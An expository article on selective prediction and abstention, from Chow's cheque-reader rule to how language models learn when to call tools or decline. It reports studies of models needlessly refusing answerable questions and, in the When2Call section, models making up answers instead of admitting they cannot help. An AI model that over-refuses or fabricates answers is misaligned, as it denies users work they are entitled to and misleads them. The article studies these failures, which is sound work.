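# Learning to abstain: training objectives and data balance for selective prediction

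## What it means for a model to abstain, and when it should

Selective prediction is the study of machine learning models that can decline to answer. An ordinary classifier assigns a label to every input, however poor the input. A selective predictor can also abstain, which means it gives no answer or takes no action, and either passes the case to a person or another system or leaves it unhandled. Much of the literature calls this a "reject option". The difficulty is deciding when to abstain, because a model passes on all of its mistakes if it never does, but is of little use if it does so whenever it might be wrong.

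Engineers met this problem early, in machines that read cheques. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation analysed it in a 1957 paper (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). The machine read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, circuits scored the signal against every possible character, and the machine chose the character with the highest score. This never fails with perfect print and noiseless electronics. But with worn ink and some noise, the circuit for "9" may score almost as high on a printed "4" as the circuit for "4" does, so the machine needs a way to refuse the character. One simple rule is to refuse whenever the second-highest score exceeds a set fraction of the highest. Chow described this rule, noted that it was not necessarily the best, and then worked out the best one.

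### The parts of a selective predictor

The predictor, written $h$, proposes an answer for every input $x$. The selector, written $g$, decides whether that answer goes out: $g(x)=1$ releases it and $g(x)=0$ withholds it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the performance of such a pair with two numbers. Coverage, $\phi$, is the share of inputs on which the system does answer. Selective risk, $R$, is the error rate among the inputs it answers:

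$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(h(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi},$$

where $y$ is the true label and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A cheque reader that answers on 900 characters out of 1,000 and gets 9 of them wrong has a coverage of 0.9 and a selective risk of 1%.

Selective risk usually rises with coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified about 93.5% of the validation images correctly when it had to label all of them. When a selector accepted only about 79% of the images, the error rate on those fell below 1%. The risk-coverage curve shows this tradeoff by plotting selective risk at every level of coverage.

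Most selectors use a confidence score from the predictor, so it matters what the score means. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 0.8. A poorly calibrated model can still rank its answers well, placing those more likely to be right above those less likely to be, and this is enough for some purposes discussed below.

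Training data can distort the score. Class imbalance is a large difference in how often the classes, or the decisions to act and to withhold, occur in training data. For example, a cheque reader's training data may contain thousands of clean digits for every illegible one. Engineers often compensate with a class weight, a factor that multiplies the loss on examples of one class. With a weight of 50, one illegible digit counts as much in training as fifty clean ones. Such a weight also shifts the probabilities the model learns to report, and the decision rule that follows uses those probabilities without correcting them.

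### Chow's rule

The abstention cost $c$ is the loss from declining to answer, on a scale where a correct answer has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1. For example, if a misread cheque costs £5 to trace and correct, a refused one costs £1 in clerk's time to key in, and a correct reading costs nothing, then $c$ is 1/5, or 0.2.

Now take a single input, and let $p$ be the probability that the predictor's proposed answer is right. Answering costs 0 with probability $p$ and 1 with probability $1-p$, which makes an expected cost of $1-p$. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is therefore the cheaper choice exactly when

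$$1-p < c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1-c.$$

This is Chow's rule, under which the model answers only when its probability $p$ of being right exceeds $1-c$, where $c$ is the cost of abstaining. When the two are equal, answering and abstaining have the same expected cost. Because the decision on each input is independent of the others, making the choice with the lower expected cost every time also minimizes the average cost. The predictor should propose the most probable label, since that maximizes $p$. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, express the rule as a threshold $t$ on the probability of the most likely class, and note that the best $t$ depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. Here, $t = 1-c$.

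With $c = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.8. Suppose five characters reach the cheque reader, and its probabilities are well calibrated:

| Input | Probability of being right | Expected cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 | answer |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | answer |
| C | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.20 | answer |
| D | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | abstain |
| E | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.20 | abstain |

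Coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. The expected selective risk is (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.15)/3, or about 8.7%. The total expected loss is 0.66, with 0.26 from the three answers and 0.40 from the two abstentions. Answering all five would give an expected loss of 1.11, and abstaining on all five would give 1.00.

A stricter selector is not necessarily better. If the threshold is raised to 0.95, the reader answers only A, with a selective risk of 1%, but the total loss rises to 0.81 because the reader now incurs a loss of 0.20 each for withholding B and C, which it would very probably have read correctly. Declining inputs that the model would have handled correctly is called over-abstention, and selective risk alone does not measure it.

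Under this rule, if abstaining carries no penalty ($c = 0$), the system should answer only when it is certain. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so there is never a reason to abstain once $c$ reaches 0.5. With ten digits, the most likely one has a probability of at least 0.1, so the same is true once $c$ reaches 0.9.

The rule's abstention rate cannot exceed the error rate the model would have if it answered every input, divided by the abstention penalty $c$. Every withheld input has an error probability of at least $c$, so these inputs alone would contribute at least $c$ times the abstention rate to that error rate. The bound follows from an inequality that Hellman and Raviv derive for two classes, and the same reasoning holds for any number of classes. For example, a model that would be wrong on 4% of all inputs should abstain on at most 20%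 of them when the penalty is 0.2. If it abstains on half, either its probabilities are inaccurate or its threshold does not match the penalty.

The rule assumes that $p$ is the true probability that the answer is correct. If the reader assigns 0.85 to C when the true rate for such characters is 0.70, the rule has it answer at an expected loss of 0.30, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 0.20. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) note in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* that confidence thresholds in general may fail when the predictor is not calibrated, and that predictors often are not.

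### When some errors cost more than others

Chow did not think that all misreadings were alike. Registering a four as an asterisk, he observed, may be less serious than registering it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk in the middle of an amount looks wrong and a nine does not. The rule extends to this case with little change. For each label the system could give, multiply the cost of each possible mistake by its probability and add up the products. The label with the smallest sum is the one to propose, and that smallest sum is the conditional risk of the input:

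$$r(x)=\min_{\hat y}\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\,\ell(y,\hat y).$$

The system should answer when $r(x) < c$. When every error costs 1, $r(x)$ is just $1-p$ and the earlier rule comes back.

Suppose that in a screening test a missed disease costs 1, a false alarm 0.25, and referral to a doctor 0.1, and let $q$ be the probability that the patient has the disease. Clearing the patient has an expected cost of $q$, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of $0.25(1-q)$. The system should therefore clear patients with $q$ below 0.1, raise the alarm when $q$ is above 0.6, and refer everyone in between. At $q = 0.2$, the model is 80% sure that there is no disease but should still refer the patient, while at $q = 0.65$ it is only 65% sure that there is disease but should raise the alarm. No single threshold on the model's confidence can produce both decisions, because the model should abstain in the case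 where it is more confident.

Binary problems with unequal costs thus need two thresholds, one for each answer. *MOBA* (2019), which addresses such problems, treats finding the two thresholds as the whole task of training the abstaining classifier. According to its survey of earlier methods, some formulations don't require a cost for abstention, but they still need the costs of the two errors, or at least their ratio.

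### Three ways to state the task

The penalty for abstaining is often hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that disengages and hands the car back to its driver. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) points to applications where errors and abstentions have different physical units. For example, errors might be measured in harm to patients and abstentions in hours of a doctor's time. Two other formulations of the task don't need a penalty for abstaining. One maximizes coverage subject to a cap on selective risk, and the other minimizes selective risk at a fixed coverage.

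| Statement of the task | What the user sets | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Price abstention | the abstention cost $c$ | how bad an abstention is next to an error; probabilities that can be taken literally |
| Cap selective risk | the highest acceptable error rate among answers | what error rate the application can bear; labelled examples for measuring it |
| Fix coverage | the smallest share of inputs to answer | how many withheld cases somebody can handle; a sample of typical inputs |

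A fixed coverage suits an office with a set number of reviewers. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this as a situation where nobody can put a precise penalty on abstention and the bottleneck is how fast the withheld inputs are processed. Fixed coverage is also the easiest requirement to turn into a threshold, and doing so needs no labels. The usual procedure, as Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, is to run the model on held-out data, rank the confidence scores, and read the threshold off the ranking. For a coverage of 80%, the threshold is the score that a fifth of the inputs fall below.

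Franc and colleagues proved that the three statements have the same form of solution. An optimal system proposes the label with the lowest expected loss, answers when the conditional risk is below some threshold, and abstains when it is above. The solutions differ only in the threshold and in how they treat inputs that fall exactly on it. To see why, suppose a system answers a risky input and abstains on a safer one that is equally common. Answering the safer input instead would lower the selective risk without changing coverage, so the original system cannot be optimal under any of the three statements.

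If the five characters are equally likely and are the only inputs, a system with coverage fixed at 0.6 answers A, B and C, as it did with an abstention penalty of 0.2. It would answer the same three at any penalty between 0.15 and 0.30, so a manager who has chosen 60% coverage can work out what range of penalties that choice implies.

Capping the selective risk at 10% gives a less obvious result. A, B and C together have a risk of 8.7%, which leaves some room under the cap. Adding D in full would bring the risk to 14%, which is too much. The optimal system answers inputs like D one time in five, at random, and that brings the selective risk to exactly 10% and the coverage to 0.64. Its threshold on confidence sits at 0.70, not at 0.90 as one might guess from a cap of 10%. The cap applies to the average over all answers, and the very safe answers make room for a few riskier ones. (When inputs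 vary continuously, exact ties are usually so rare that no coin-tossing is needed.)

The three statements are equivalent for a single known population of inputs, but they lead to different behaviour when the population changes. With a fixed penalty $c$ for abstaining, the threshold depends only on $c$, so the cheque reader abstains more often when a badly printed batch arrives. If it has to keep coverage at 60%, it must answer on less legible characters instead. With a cap on selective risk, someone would have to notice the change and measure the risk again.

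As an alternative to minimising expected cost, Chow's 1957 paper proposes minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, which is the fixed-coverage problem. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* credits Chow with solving it, although Franc and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier formal definition of the problem.

A second apparent disagreement matters more in practice. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that thresholds on confidence are suboptimal when the predictor is not the best possible one, whereas a theorem by Franc and colleagues shows that a threshold is optimal for any fixed predictor. Both can be right, because the theorem applies the threshold to the true risk of the predictor's answers, which an imperfect predictor's own confidence may misstate. If abstaining carries a set penalty, the probabilities must be correct in absolute terms, at least near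 the threshold. If the goal is a fixed coverage or a capped risk, they only need to rank the inputs correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv defend the use of raw network outputs for this reason, since these may rank inputs well even if they are poor probabilities.

### Reasons to abstain

Chow's rule takes $p$ as given and does not cover why $p$ might be low or why an estimate of it might be unreliable. The reason matters for training because it determines which examples would help.

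Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace ambiguity in an input to two causes. The first is that the same features may go with different labels, as when a worn character could equally be a 4 or a 9, perhaps because the measurement that would distinguish them is missing. The second is that the model may be too simple, as when it uses a straight line to separate classes that a curve divides. More training data of the same sort fixes neither problem. A better measurement would help with the first and a richer model with the second, but until one is available, it is sensible for the model to abstain.

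An input may instead be unfamiliar, too unlike the training examples for the model to rely on what it learned from them. The causes that Hendrickx and colleagues list are gaps in the training set, inputs designed to mislead the model, broken sensors, and gradual drift in the world that the data come from. The estimate of $p$ is unreliable on such inputs, because a classifier's class probabilities add up to one however strange the input is, and the model has had no chance to learn how often it is right on inputs of this kind. A selector for unfamiliar inputs can therefore work as a filter in front of the predictor, comparing each input with the training set and ignoring the predictor's confidence. Because this filter is independent of the predictor, it learns nothing from the predictor's mistakes. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023)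 extends the formal task statements to populations that contain unfamiliar inputs, including a version with explicit costs.

Some requests have no right answer. A cheque may have nothing written in the amount box, or a user may ask an assistant to book a flight without naming a date, or to do something for which it has no tool. In such cases $p$ is zero for every answer on offer, and Chow's rule calls for abstention whenever the penalty for abstaining is below 1. But the model's estimate of $p$ can again be wrong. A model that spreads its probability over a fixed list of labels or tools compares the options only with one another, so it can give one of them 0.95 when all of them are wrong. Unless the model can also express "none of these", its confidence in the best option is little evidence that any option is good. The penalty for abstaining may also differ in these cases, because asking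 the user for a missing date takes only a few seconds and the request can then go ahead.

Finally, somebody else may be better placed to decide. Abstention then becomes deferral, in which a named person or model makes the decision, with its own accuracy and cost. Mao and colleagues treat deferral as a special case of abstention, and their formulation lets the cost $c(x)$ vary from input to input, as deferral requires. If the expert is right with probability $e$ and charges a fee $f$ on the same cost scale, the expected cost of deferring is $(1-e)+f$. The system should compare this with the model's own expected cost, since low confidence alone doesn't justify deferral. The model is right on character C with probability 0.85, so its expected cost is 0.15. An expert who is right 98% of the time and charges 0.05 has an expected cost of 0.07, so the system should defer on C even though it cleared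 the old threshold. On character E, the model is right with probability only 0.45, but if the expert would be right with probability 0.40, deferring costs 0.65 against the model's 0.55, so the model should keep the case.

Researchers have also proposed reasons to abstain other than likely error. The system that Lenders and colleagues built can withhold a confident prediction for human review when checks against rules and similar past cases suggest that the prediction discriminates against a group.

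### Where abstention can be built in

Designers can add abstention to a model in three ways. The simplest is a confidence threshold, which leaves an existing predictor unchanged and withholds any answer whose score is too low. For a neural network, the usual score is the softmax response, the largest class probability that the classifier outputs. The second is a trained selector, a separate function that learns from examples when to withhold an answer. It can be trained alongside the predictor or afterward, and it can detect signs of error that the confidence score misses. The third is an extra "abstain" class, which lets a single model learn both what to answer and when not to. The system abstains whenever that class scores highest.

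## Why models learn to act before they learn to hold back

A trained selector or an "abstain" class has to learn from examples in which holding back is right, and most training sets contain few of them. A model will therefore probably learn to act first and to hold back later, if at all. Acting may come first because it is more common in the data and has clearer cues, but this is only a hypothesis, and a different data set can reverse either condition. A model may also act even when it has the information it needs to hold back.

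### When most examples call for action

Frequency matters even in a model that cannot see its input. Such a model has a single parameter, a bias $b$, and gives every input the same probability of "act":

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}.$$

Suppose that 95 of 100 training examples call for acting and 5 for withholding. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right decision. Under this loss, each act example pushes $b$ up with strength $1-p$, and each withhold example pushes it down with strength $p$. At the start, $b=0$ and $p=0.5$, so the act examples together push 19 times as hard as the withhold examples. The bias rises until the two sides balance:

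$$95(1-p)=5p, \quad\text{so}\quad p=0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad b=\log 19\approx 2.94.$$

| | At the start | Once the bias has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "act" | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Total push from the 95 act examples | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| Total push from the 5 withhold examples | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Loss on each act example | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Loss on each withhold example | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Average loss | 0.69 | 0.20 |

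The average loss has fallen by about 70%, while the loss on each withhold example has more than quadrupled. The model now assigns 95% confidence to "act" on every input, including the five where acting is wrong. This is the best prediction for a model that can't tell inputs apart, and it is calibrated, since 95% of the inputs do call for acting. Under Chow's rule, the model should act on every input whenever the penalty for abstaining is more than 0.05.

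Suppose the model also has one input feature, which is present in every withhold example and in no act example. At the start, the net push on the bias is 45 and the push on this feature's weight is only 2.5, so gradient descent moves the bias 18 times as fast. Once the bias has settled, the net push on it is zero and the push on the feature's weight has grown to 4.75. The model then begins to learn when to withhold. If the withhold examples have five different causes, each with its own feature, each feature gets only a fifth of that push and the model learns it more slowly.

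Real networks go through a similar phase. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, studied the single output that gives the lowest average loss when a model ignores its input. In the example above, this "optimal constant solution" is a 95% probability of "act" for every input. The paper's theory concerns linear networks, which learn the relation between inputs and outputs as separate components, the strongest first. A bias term works like an extra input that equals 1 for every example, so it strengthens the component that ties the average input to the average output. Rubruck and colleagues prove that, if the data are symmetrical in a certain way, this component is the strongest and the network learns it first, even when the bias starts at zero.

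They tested this on a task with a hierarchy of labels, some of which apply to many inputs and others to few. They measured the correct-rejection rate, which is how often a learner leaves out a label that does not apply. This is itself a form of holding back. Linear networks with bias terms, convolutional networks looking at handwritten digits, and people who spent three days learning which plants go with which planets all got worse at first on the labels at the top of the hierarchy. They gave the common labels too freely. (The experiment can't show whether the human bias has the same cause as the one in the networks.)

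Removing the bias terms stopped the drift towards a constant output in linear networks but not in convolutional ones. The digit images resemble one another, and this shared content can act as a bias. When the researchers put each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped, the drift disappeared. The prompts given to a tool-using model probably share much more than digit images do, because the same instructions and format rules precede every request. If the result carries over, such a model should tend to give the same response to every request early in training.

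Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, worked out when a training step makes the rare class worse. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the other way. Let $g_r$ be the gradient from the rare class, $g_c$ the gradient from the common class, $\alpha$ the angle between them, and $C=\|g_c\|/\|g_r\|$ the ratio of their lengths. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the rare class's loss by about

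$$-\eta\,\|g_r\|^2\,(1+C\cos\alpha).$$

The loss on withhold examples, the rare class, falls only if $1+C\cos\alpha$ is positive. When the two classes' gradients have equal length, this holds at any angle short of direct opposition. When the common class's gradient is 60 times as long, it fails once the angle exceeds about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict between the gradients raises the rare class's loss. In the bias-only model the two gradients are directly opposed, so the loss on withhold examples rises until $C$ has dropped from 19 to 1, at $p=0.95$.

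In an experiment with 60 common examples for each rare one, recall on the common class (the share of its examples that the network labelled correctly) went to 1 within the first epoch, or pass through the data. Recall on the rare class fell to 0. Francazi and colleagues call this the "minority initial drop". To test the explanation, they rescaled the two classes' gradients to equal length at every step, and the drop disappeared. After about 200 epochs, the rescaled version had done better than ordinary training did in 3,500.

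Equalizing the lengths was not enough when the network trained on small batches, as most networks do. If 5% of the training examples are withhold examples, a batch of 32 contains 1.6 of them on average, and about one batch in five contains none. The gradient from so few examples has a noisy direction, which further weakens the signal from the rare class. The drop disappeared only when the researchers also corrected for this noise, for instance by filling each batch with equal numbers from both classes.

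Their analysis also limits the role of frequency. The ratio $C$ governs learning, and it follows the class counts only early in training. Later it depends on other things, such as how difficult each class is. So a class can fall behind because its examples are hard, even if it has as many examples as the other class.

*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 30 standard two-class data sets. On most of them, accuracy on the rare class's training examples fell to 0% before it recovered, while accuracy on the common class reached at least 99% within three epochs. The networks eventually fit the rare examples, but they did worse on new examples of the rare class than on new examples of the common one, so recovery in training doesn't prove that a model has learned when to hold back.

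Some highly imbalanced data sets showed no initial drop. One, on network intrusion, had 110 common examples for each rare one, but its classes were very well separated, with a silhouette coefficient (a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1) of 0.91. A protein data set was just as imbalanced and less well separated, but it had more than 1,290 rare examples, and the network learned the rare class slowly without the drop. A bacterial data set with a much milder ratio of 36 to 1 did show the drop, and it had only 7 rare examples. These data sets differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one factor, but it suggests that the ratio alone is a poor predictor of the drop.

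All of this evidence comes from classifiers trained from scratch. A language model fine-tuned to call tools already has many useful features and may not need to pass through a constant phase, but there is some sign that frequency still matters. *Hammer* (2024) reports that fine-tuning small language models on a collection of function-calling examples made them better at choosing the right function and worse at recognizing when none of the functions fitted. A shift towards a constant "call" would produce this result, but the finding concerns the finished models and doesn't show the order in which they learned.

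### When the cue for acting is easier to see

Acting may be easier to learn than abstaining, even if the training examples are balanced. Suppose a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only available tool checks prices for the Nintendo Switch. The tool has fields for the game's title and the region, and the model can easily match both to the request. To recognize that it shouldn't call the tool, the model has to compare the tool's purpose with the user's and detect that they differ.

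This example comes from *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which names the resulting error "structural alignment bias", the tendency to call a tool because the details of a request fit its parameters, even though the tool can't do what the user wants. Most training data would not penalize this habit if a tool whose parameters can all be filled is usually the right one. The paper doesn't establish that this causes the bias, and leaves open whether the bias arises in general pre-training or in fine-tuning for tool use.

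To measure it, they separated whether a request's details fit a tool's parameters from whether the tool serves the request's purpose, which earlier tests had mixed. They wrote 101 tool templates and turned each into a family of tools with the same parameters but different purposes, such as one price checker per console. They then paired requests meant for one tool with another from the same family, which gave 5,050 cases where every detail fits but any call is wrong. They tested five models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other developers had fine-tuned for tool use.

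When the researchers paired requests with tools at random, each model made wrong calls in at most 0.16% of cases. On the matched cases, the rate ranged from 10.5% to 41.9%. The rate rose further as they added parameters that the request could fill. On a held-out part of the data, Qwen3-8B made wrong calls in 30% of the basic cases, and in 52%, 66%, 76% and 82% of cases with one, two, three and four extra parameters. The highest rate for any model on the full set was 90.4%.

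The researchers also changed the match directly. In cases with one extra parameter, they replaced a single parameter with one that the request did not mention, without changing the tool's purpose. Wrong calls fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for Watt-Tool-8B, one of the two Llama-based models. This is good evidence that the match causes many of the calls. The drops may somewhat overstate the effect, because a parameter with no value is itself a reason to hold off and ask the user.

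These models almost always decline on random pairs, where nothing about the tool fits, which counts against any general claim that models cannot hold back. They fail to decline when the tool's purpose is the only thing wrong.

The standard test of this ability is the irrelevance category of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark of tool use. In each case, the model receives a request and some functions, none of which can fulfill the request. The model passes if it explains that no function applies or simply replies without a call, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025). A separate relevance category checks that the model does call a function when one is appropriate. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that top-tier models declined correctly in 80.2% of irrelevance cases on average and open-source models in 62.5%.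 The top-tier models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the figure may not describe newer ones.

These rates are hard to reconcile with random pairing. Liu and colleagues count BFCL among the tests that mostly pair requests and tools at random, yet the open-source models that Zeng and colleagues ran failed more than a third of its irrelevance cases. The two groups used different models and prompts, and some BFCL cases may offer tools that fit the request better than a random one would, but neither paper resolves the discrepancy. An irrelevance score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how closely the wrong tools resemble the right ones.

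Choosing a function and deciding whether to use one at all are separate skills. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98.4% accuracy at picking the right function from a list, and this hardly changed as the list grew from 2 functions to 64. On BFCL cases that tested whether any function applied, accuracy was 52%. With only 100 of these cases, the margin of error is about ten points either way, far smaller than the gap between the two accuracies. The wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.78, so a confidence threshold of 0.7 would have let many of them through.

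### When the information is there and the model still acts

Liu and colleagues found that telling models to refuse when no tool was suitable lowered the rate of wrong calls by only 11 percentage points on average. They had more success changing the networks' internals. They identified one set of attention links that compares the tool's purpose with the user's goal, and another that matches details to parameters. Wrong calls tended to occur when the first set was weak and the second was strong. Strengthening the first and weakening the second cut wrong calls by 46 points, with little change in performance on ordinary tool tasks. So at least some of the information needed to decline was already in the networks, but it had too little influence on the output.

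Tool overuse, where a model calls a tool it does not need, provides similar evidence. The tool may work well, and holding back means answering directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark of arithmetic, factual and step-by-step tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to name the capital of France, and a hard one might be to multiply trillion-scale numbers or give a fact about an invented entity. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

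Sun and colleagues then tested whether the models' internal activations indicated that these calls were unnecessary. They ran each task without tools and labelled it "tool needed" if the model failed. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's activations after it had read the task but before it had written anything. For the six models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen task that needs a tool gets a higher score than one that does not, and guessing would give 0.5. The probe also worked within each level of difficulty, so it wasn't just telling easy tasks from hard ones.

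Prompting made poor use of this information. Telling Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive reduced its calls at every level, but each call avoided reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped somewhat on easy tasks, but it caused the Llama models to describe tool calls without making them. The probe worked better. When Sun and colleagues used its prediction to begin the model's reply with a sentence saying whether a tool was needed, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points.

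The word "know" in that paper's title is a little strong. A probe can succeed by picking up anything that correlates with failure, such as the length of the numbers in a sum, and the rest of the network may not use the information in the activations. The steering result is more persuasive because it shows that the information is good enough to improve decisions.

Zeng and colleagues instead attribute overuse to models misjudging the limits of their own knowledge. They gave models mathematics problems with and without a Python interpreter. With it, the models averaged 0.93 tool calls per problem on those they could usually solve unaided. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per problem even on those it had solved without tools in more than 90% of 1,024 attempts, and often made none on problems it almost never solved alone. Their evidence shows only that calls don't track need, which would also be true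 if a model's internal estimate of need was accurate and did not affect its choice. The probe results favour this second explanation, at least for the models and tasks that Sun and colleagues examined.

Overuse of tools may also be a sensible response to how developers train models. By the argument behind Chow's rule, a model should call a tool when the gain in its chance of being right outweighs the penalty for the call. If training doesn't penalize calls, any gain is enough. Zeng and colleagues formalize this argument, and they found that calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a reward for correct answers alone. The lack of a penalty can't be the whole explanation, because access to tools lowered accuracy on the easier problems, by 6.8 points on average for the top-tier models. Some of that drop is probably regression to the mean, since the runs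 without tools seem to have been used both to select the easier problems and to set the baseline.

A preference for acting can also come from the prompt. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss". Qwen3-8B called a tool for the first and answered in text for the second. Its average probability of calling a tool was 0.85 for requests with neutral wording and 0.004 for requests for analysis. The part of the prompt that specifies the format of a tool call caused this default of calling tools. The model made almost no calls when that part was removed, and nearly always called when the prompt contained only that part, whatever the kind of request.

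Verbs like "discuss" activated features in the network that worked against the default, while verbs like "write" had little effect on it. The model therefore tended to call unless a specific signal opposed it. Gong and colleagues found the same mechanism in seven models from three families. It resembles the toy model above, in which a constant favours "act" and features have to overcome it. But they studied fully trained models and kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so their results don't show which part the models learned first. The default also depended on there being a task, since empty messages and unrelated questions did not lead to calls.

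### When models learn to hold back first

The argument from frequency also applies when most examples call for withholding. If 95 of 100 do, the bias settles at −2.94, and the model withholds on everything until it learns the features that call for acting. With equal numbers, the bias stays at zero, and the order in which the model learns the two decisions depends on which has the clearer cues. That can be withholding, since an empty amount box on a cheque is at least as easy to recognize as a handwritten digit.

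In language models, the wording of refusals may also matter. The same stock refusal can follow almost any request, while a correct tool call has to name a particular function and fill in its arguments. If many training examples end in the same refusal, a model can easily lower its loss by always producing it, much as the toy model could by always acting. This may explain the finding in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) that refusal templates in public training data taught a small model not to call tools.

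## Choosing the examples that teach abstention, and how many to use

A model can learn the wrong lesson from examples of abstention, as the small model did from those refusal templates. The developer wants it to decline in certain situations, but the model sees only inputs and responses, and it may pick up any feature that separates the examples ending in a refusal from the rest. Work on question answering and tool use points to roughly this procedure for choosing the examples:

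1. List the situations in which the model should abstain, with the right response for each.
2. Make examples of every situation.
3. Match them with almost identical examples in which the model should act.
4. Choose what share of the training set should call for abstention.
5. Train the model.
6. Test both decisions, on inputs that come from a different source than the training data.

The list in step 1 needs to include the right responses because "don't act" covers several of them. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) sorts the replies of tool-using models into four kinds: calling a tool, asking for a missing detail, admitting inability, and answering directly. All its questions need a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models and Salesforce's xLAM models often avoided a wrong call, but they rarely admitted that they couldn't help and instead made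 up an answer or asked for more information.

Step 6 covers both abstaining and answering because a model can do well on either one by always doing it. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) includes a ranking from BFCL in which one configuration of Mistral-Small recognized 99.6% of the cases where no function applied but got only 2% of the simple calls right.

### Labels from the model's own answers

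In question answering, the right label often depends on the model. A model should answer "Who won the 1934 Tour de France?" if it has learned the answer, and reply "I don't know" if it hasn't. Developers therefore have the model answer each training question several times and compare its answers with a reference. If $k$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, $k/n$ estimates $p$, the probability of being right. The training target is the answer if $k/n$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and "I don't know" if it doesn't. By Chow's rule, $\tau$ should be about $1-c$, where $c$ is the penalty for abstaining.

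*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to use this kind of sampling. It scored models both on declining questions they couldn't answer and on needlessly declining questions they could. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) compared a single answer per question with the reference answer, which it kept as the training target, adding a statement that the model was sure or unsure of it. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sampled ten answers to each trivia question and made the target a refusal when too few were right. After supervised fine-tuning on these targets, the model declined many of the questions it didn't know the answer to, but also some that it could have answered.

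The threshold alone can produce such over-abstention. Suppose $c$ is 0.2, so the model should answer whenever it would be right more than 80% of the time. A cautious developer might count a question as known only if all ten sampled answers are right. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time then passes with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The other 65% of these questions are labeled "I don't know", although the model should answer them. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, its best prediction is a refusal with probability 0.65 on every question, and if it always gives its most probable response, it will decline them all.

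Requiring only eight right answers out of ten reduces wrong refusals to 7% of these questions. But it also accepts 38% of the questions that the model gets right only 70% of the time and should decline. Taking more samples per question reduces both errors.

Such labels also become outdated, because they record what the model could answer before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes that. In *R-Tuning*, for example, the target for a question the model got wrong is the correct answer followed by a statement of being unsure. If the model learns the answer from this target, the statement is no longer true. With plain "I don't know" targets, the model may learn the fact from another training example, and the label then trains it to deny something it knows. The model has no obvious way to limit this to newly learned facts, so it will probably also decline some questions it could answer before fine-tuning.

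The reverse can happen too, if fine-tuning makes the model forget an answer that the labels count as known. And labels made with one model are wrong for another from the start. A stronger model that trains on a weaker model's labels learns to decline questions that it could have answered. The straightforward remedy is to sample again after each round of training, at the price of $n$ new answers per question. (Reinforcement learning largely avoids the problem, since it scores the answers that the current model gives.)

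Matching refusals with answered questions is harder here than in tool use, because two questions can have the same wording and differ only in how well the model knows the subject. The model may know when Einstein was born but not when an obscure physicist was. If the training set has many refusals for obscure people and few answers about moderately known ones, the model can predict a refusal from an unfamiliar name alone. Refusals are more usefully matched with questions of the same form, about names of similar rarity, that the model answers correctly.

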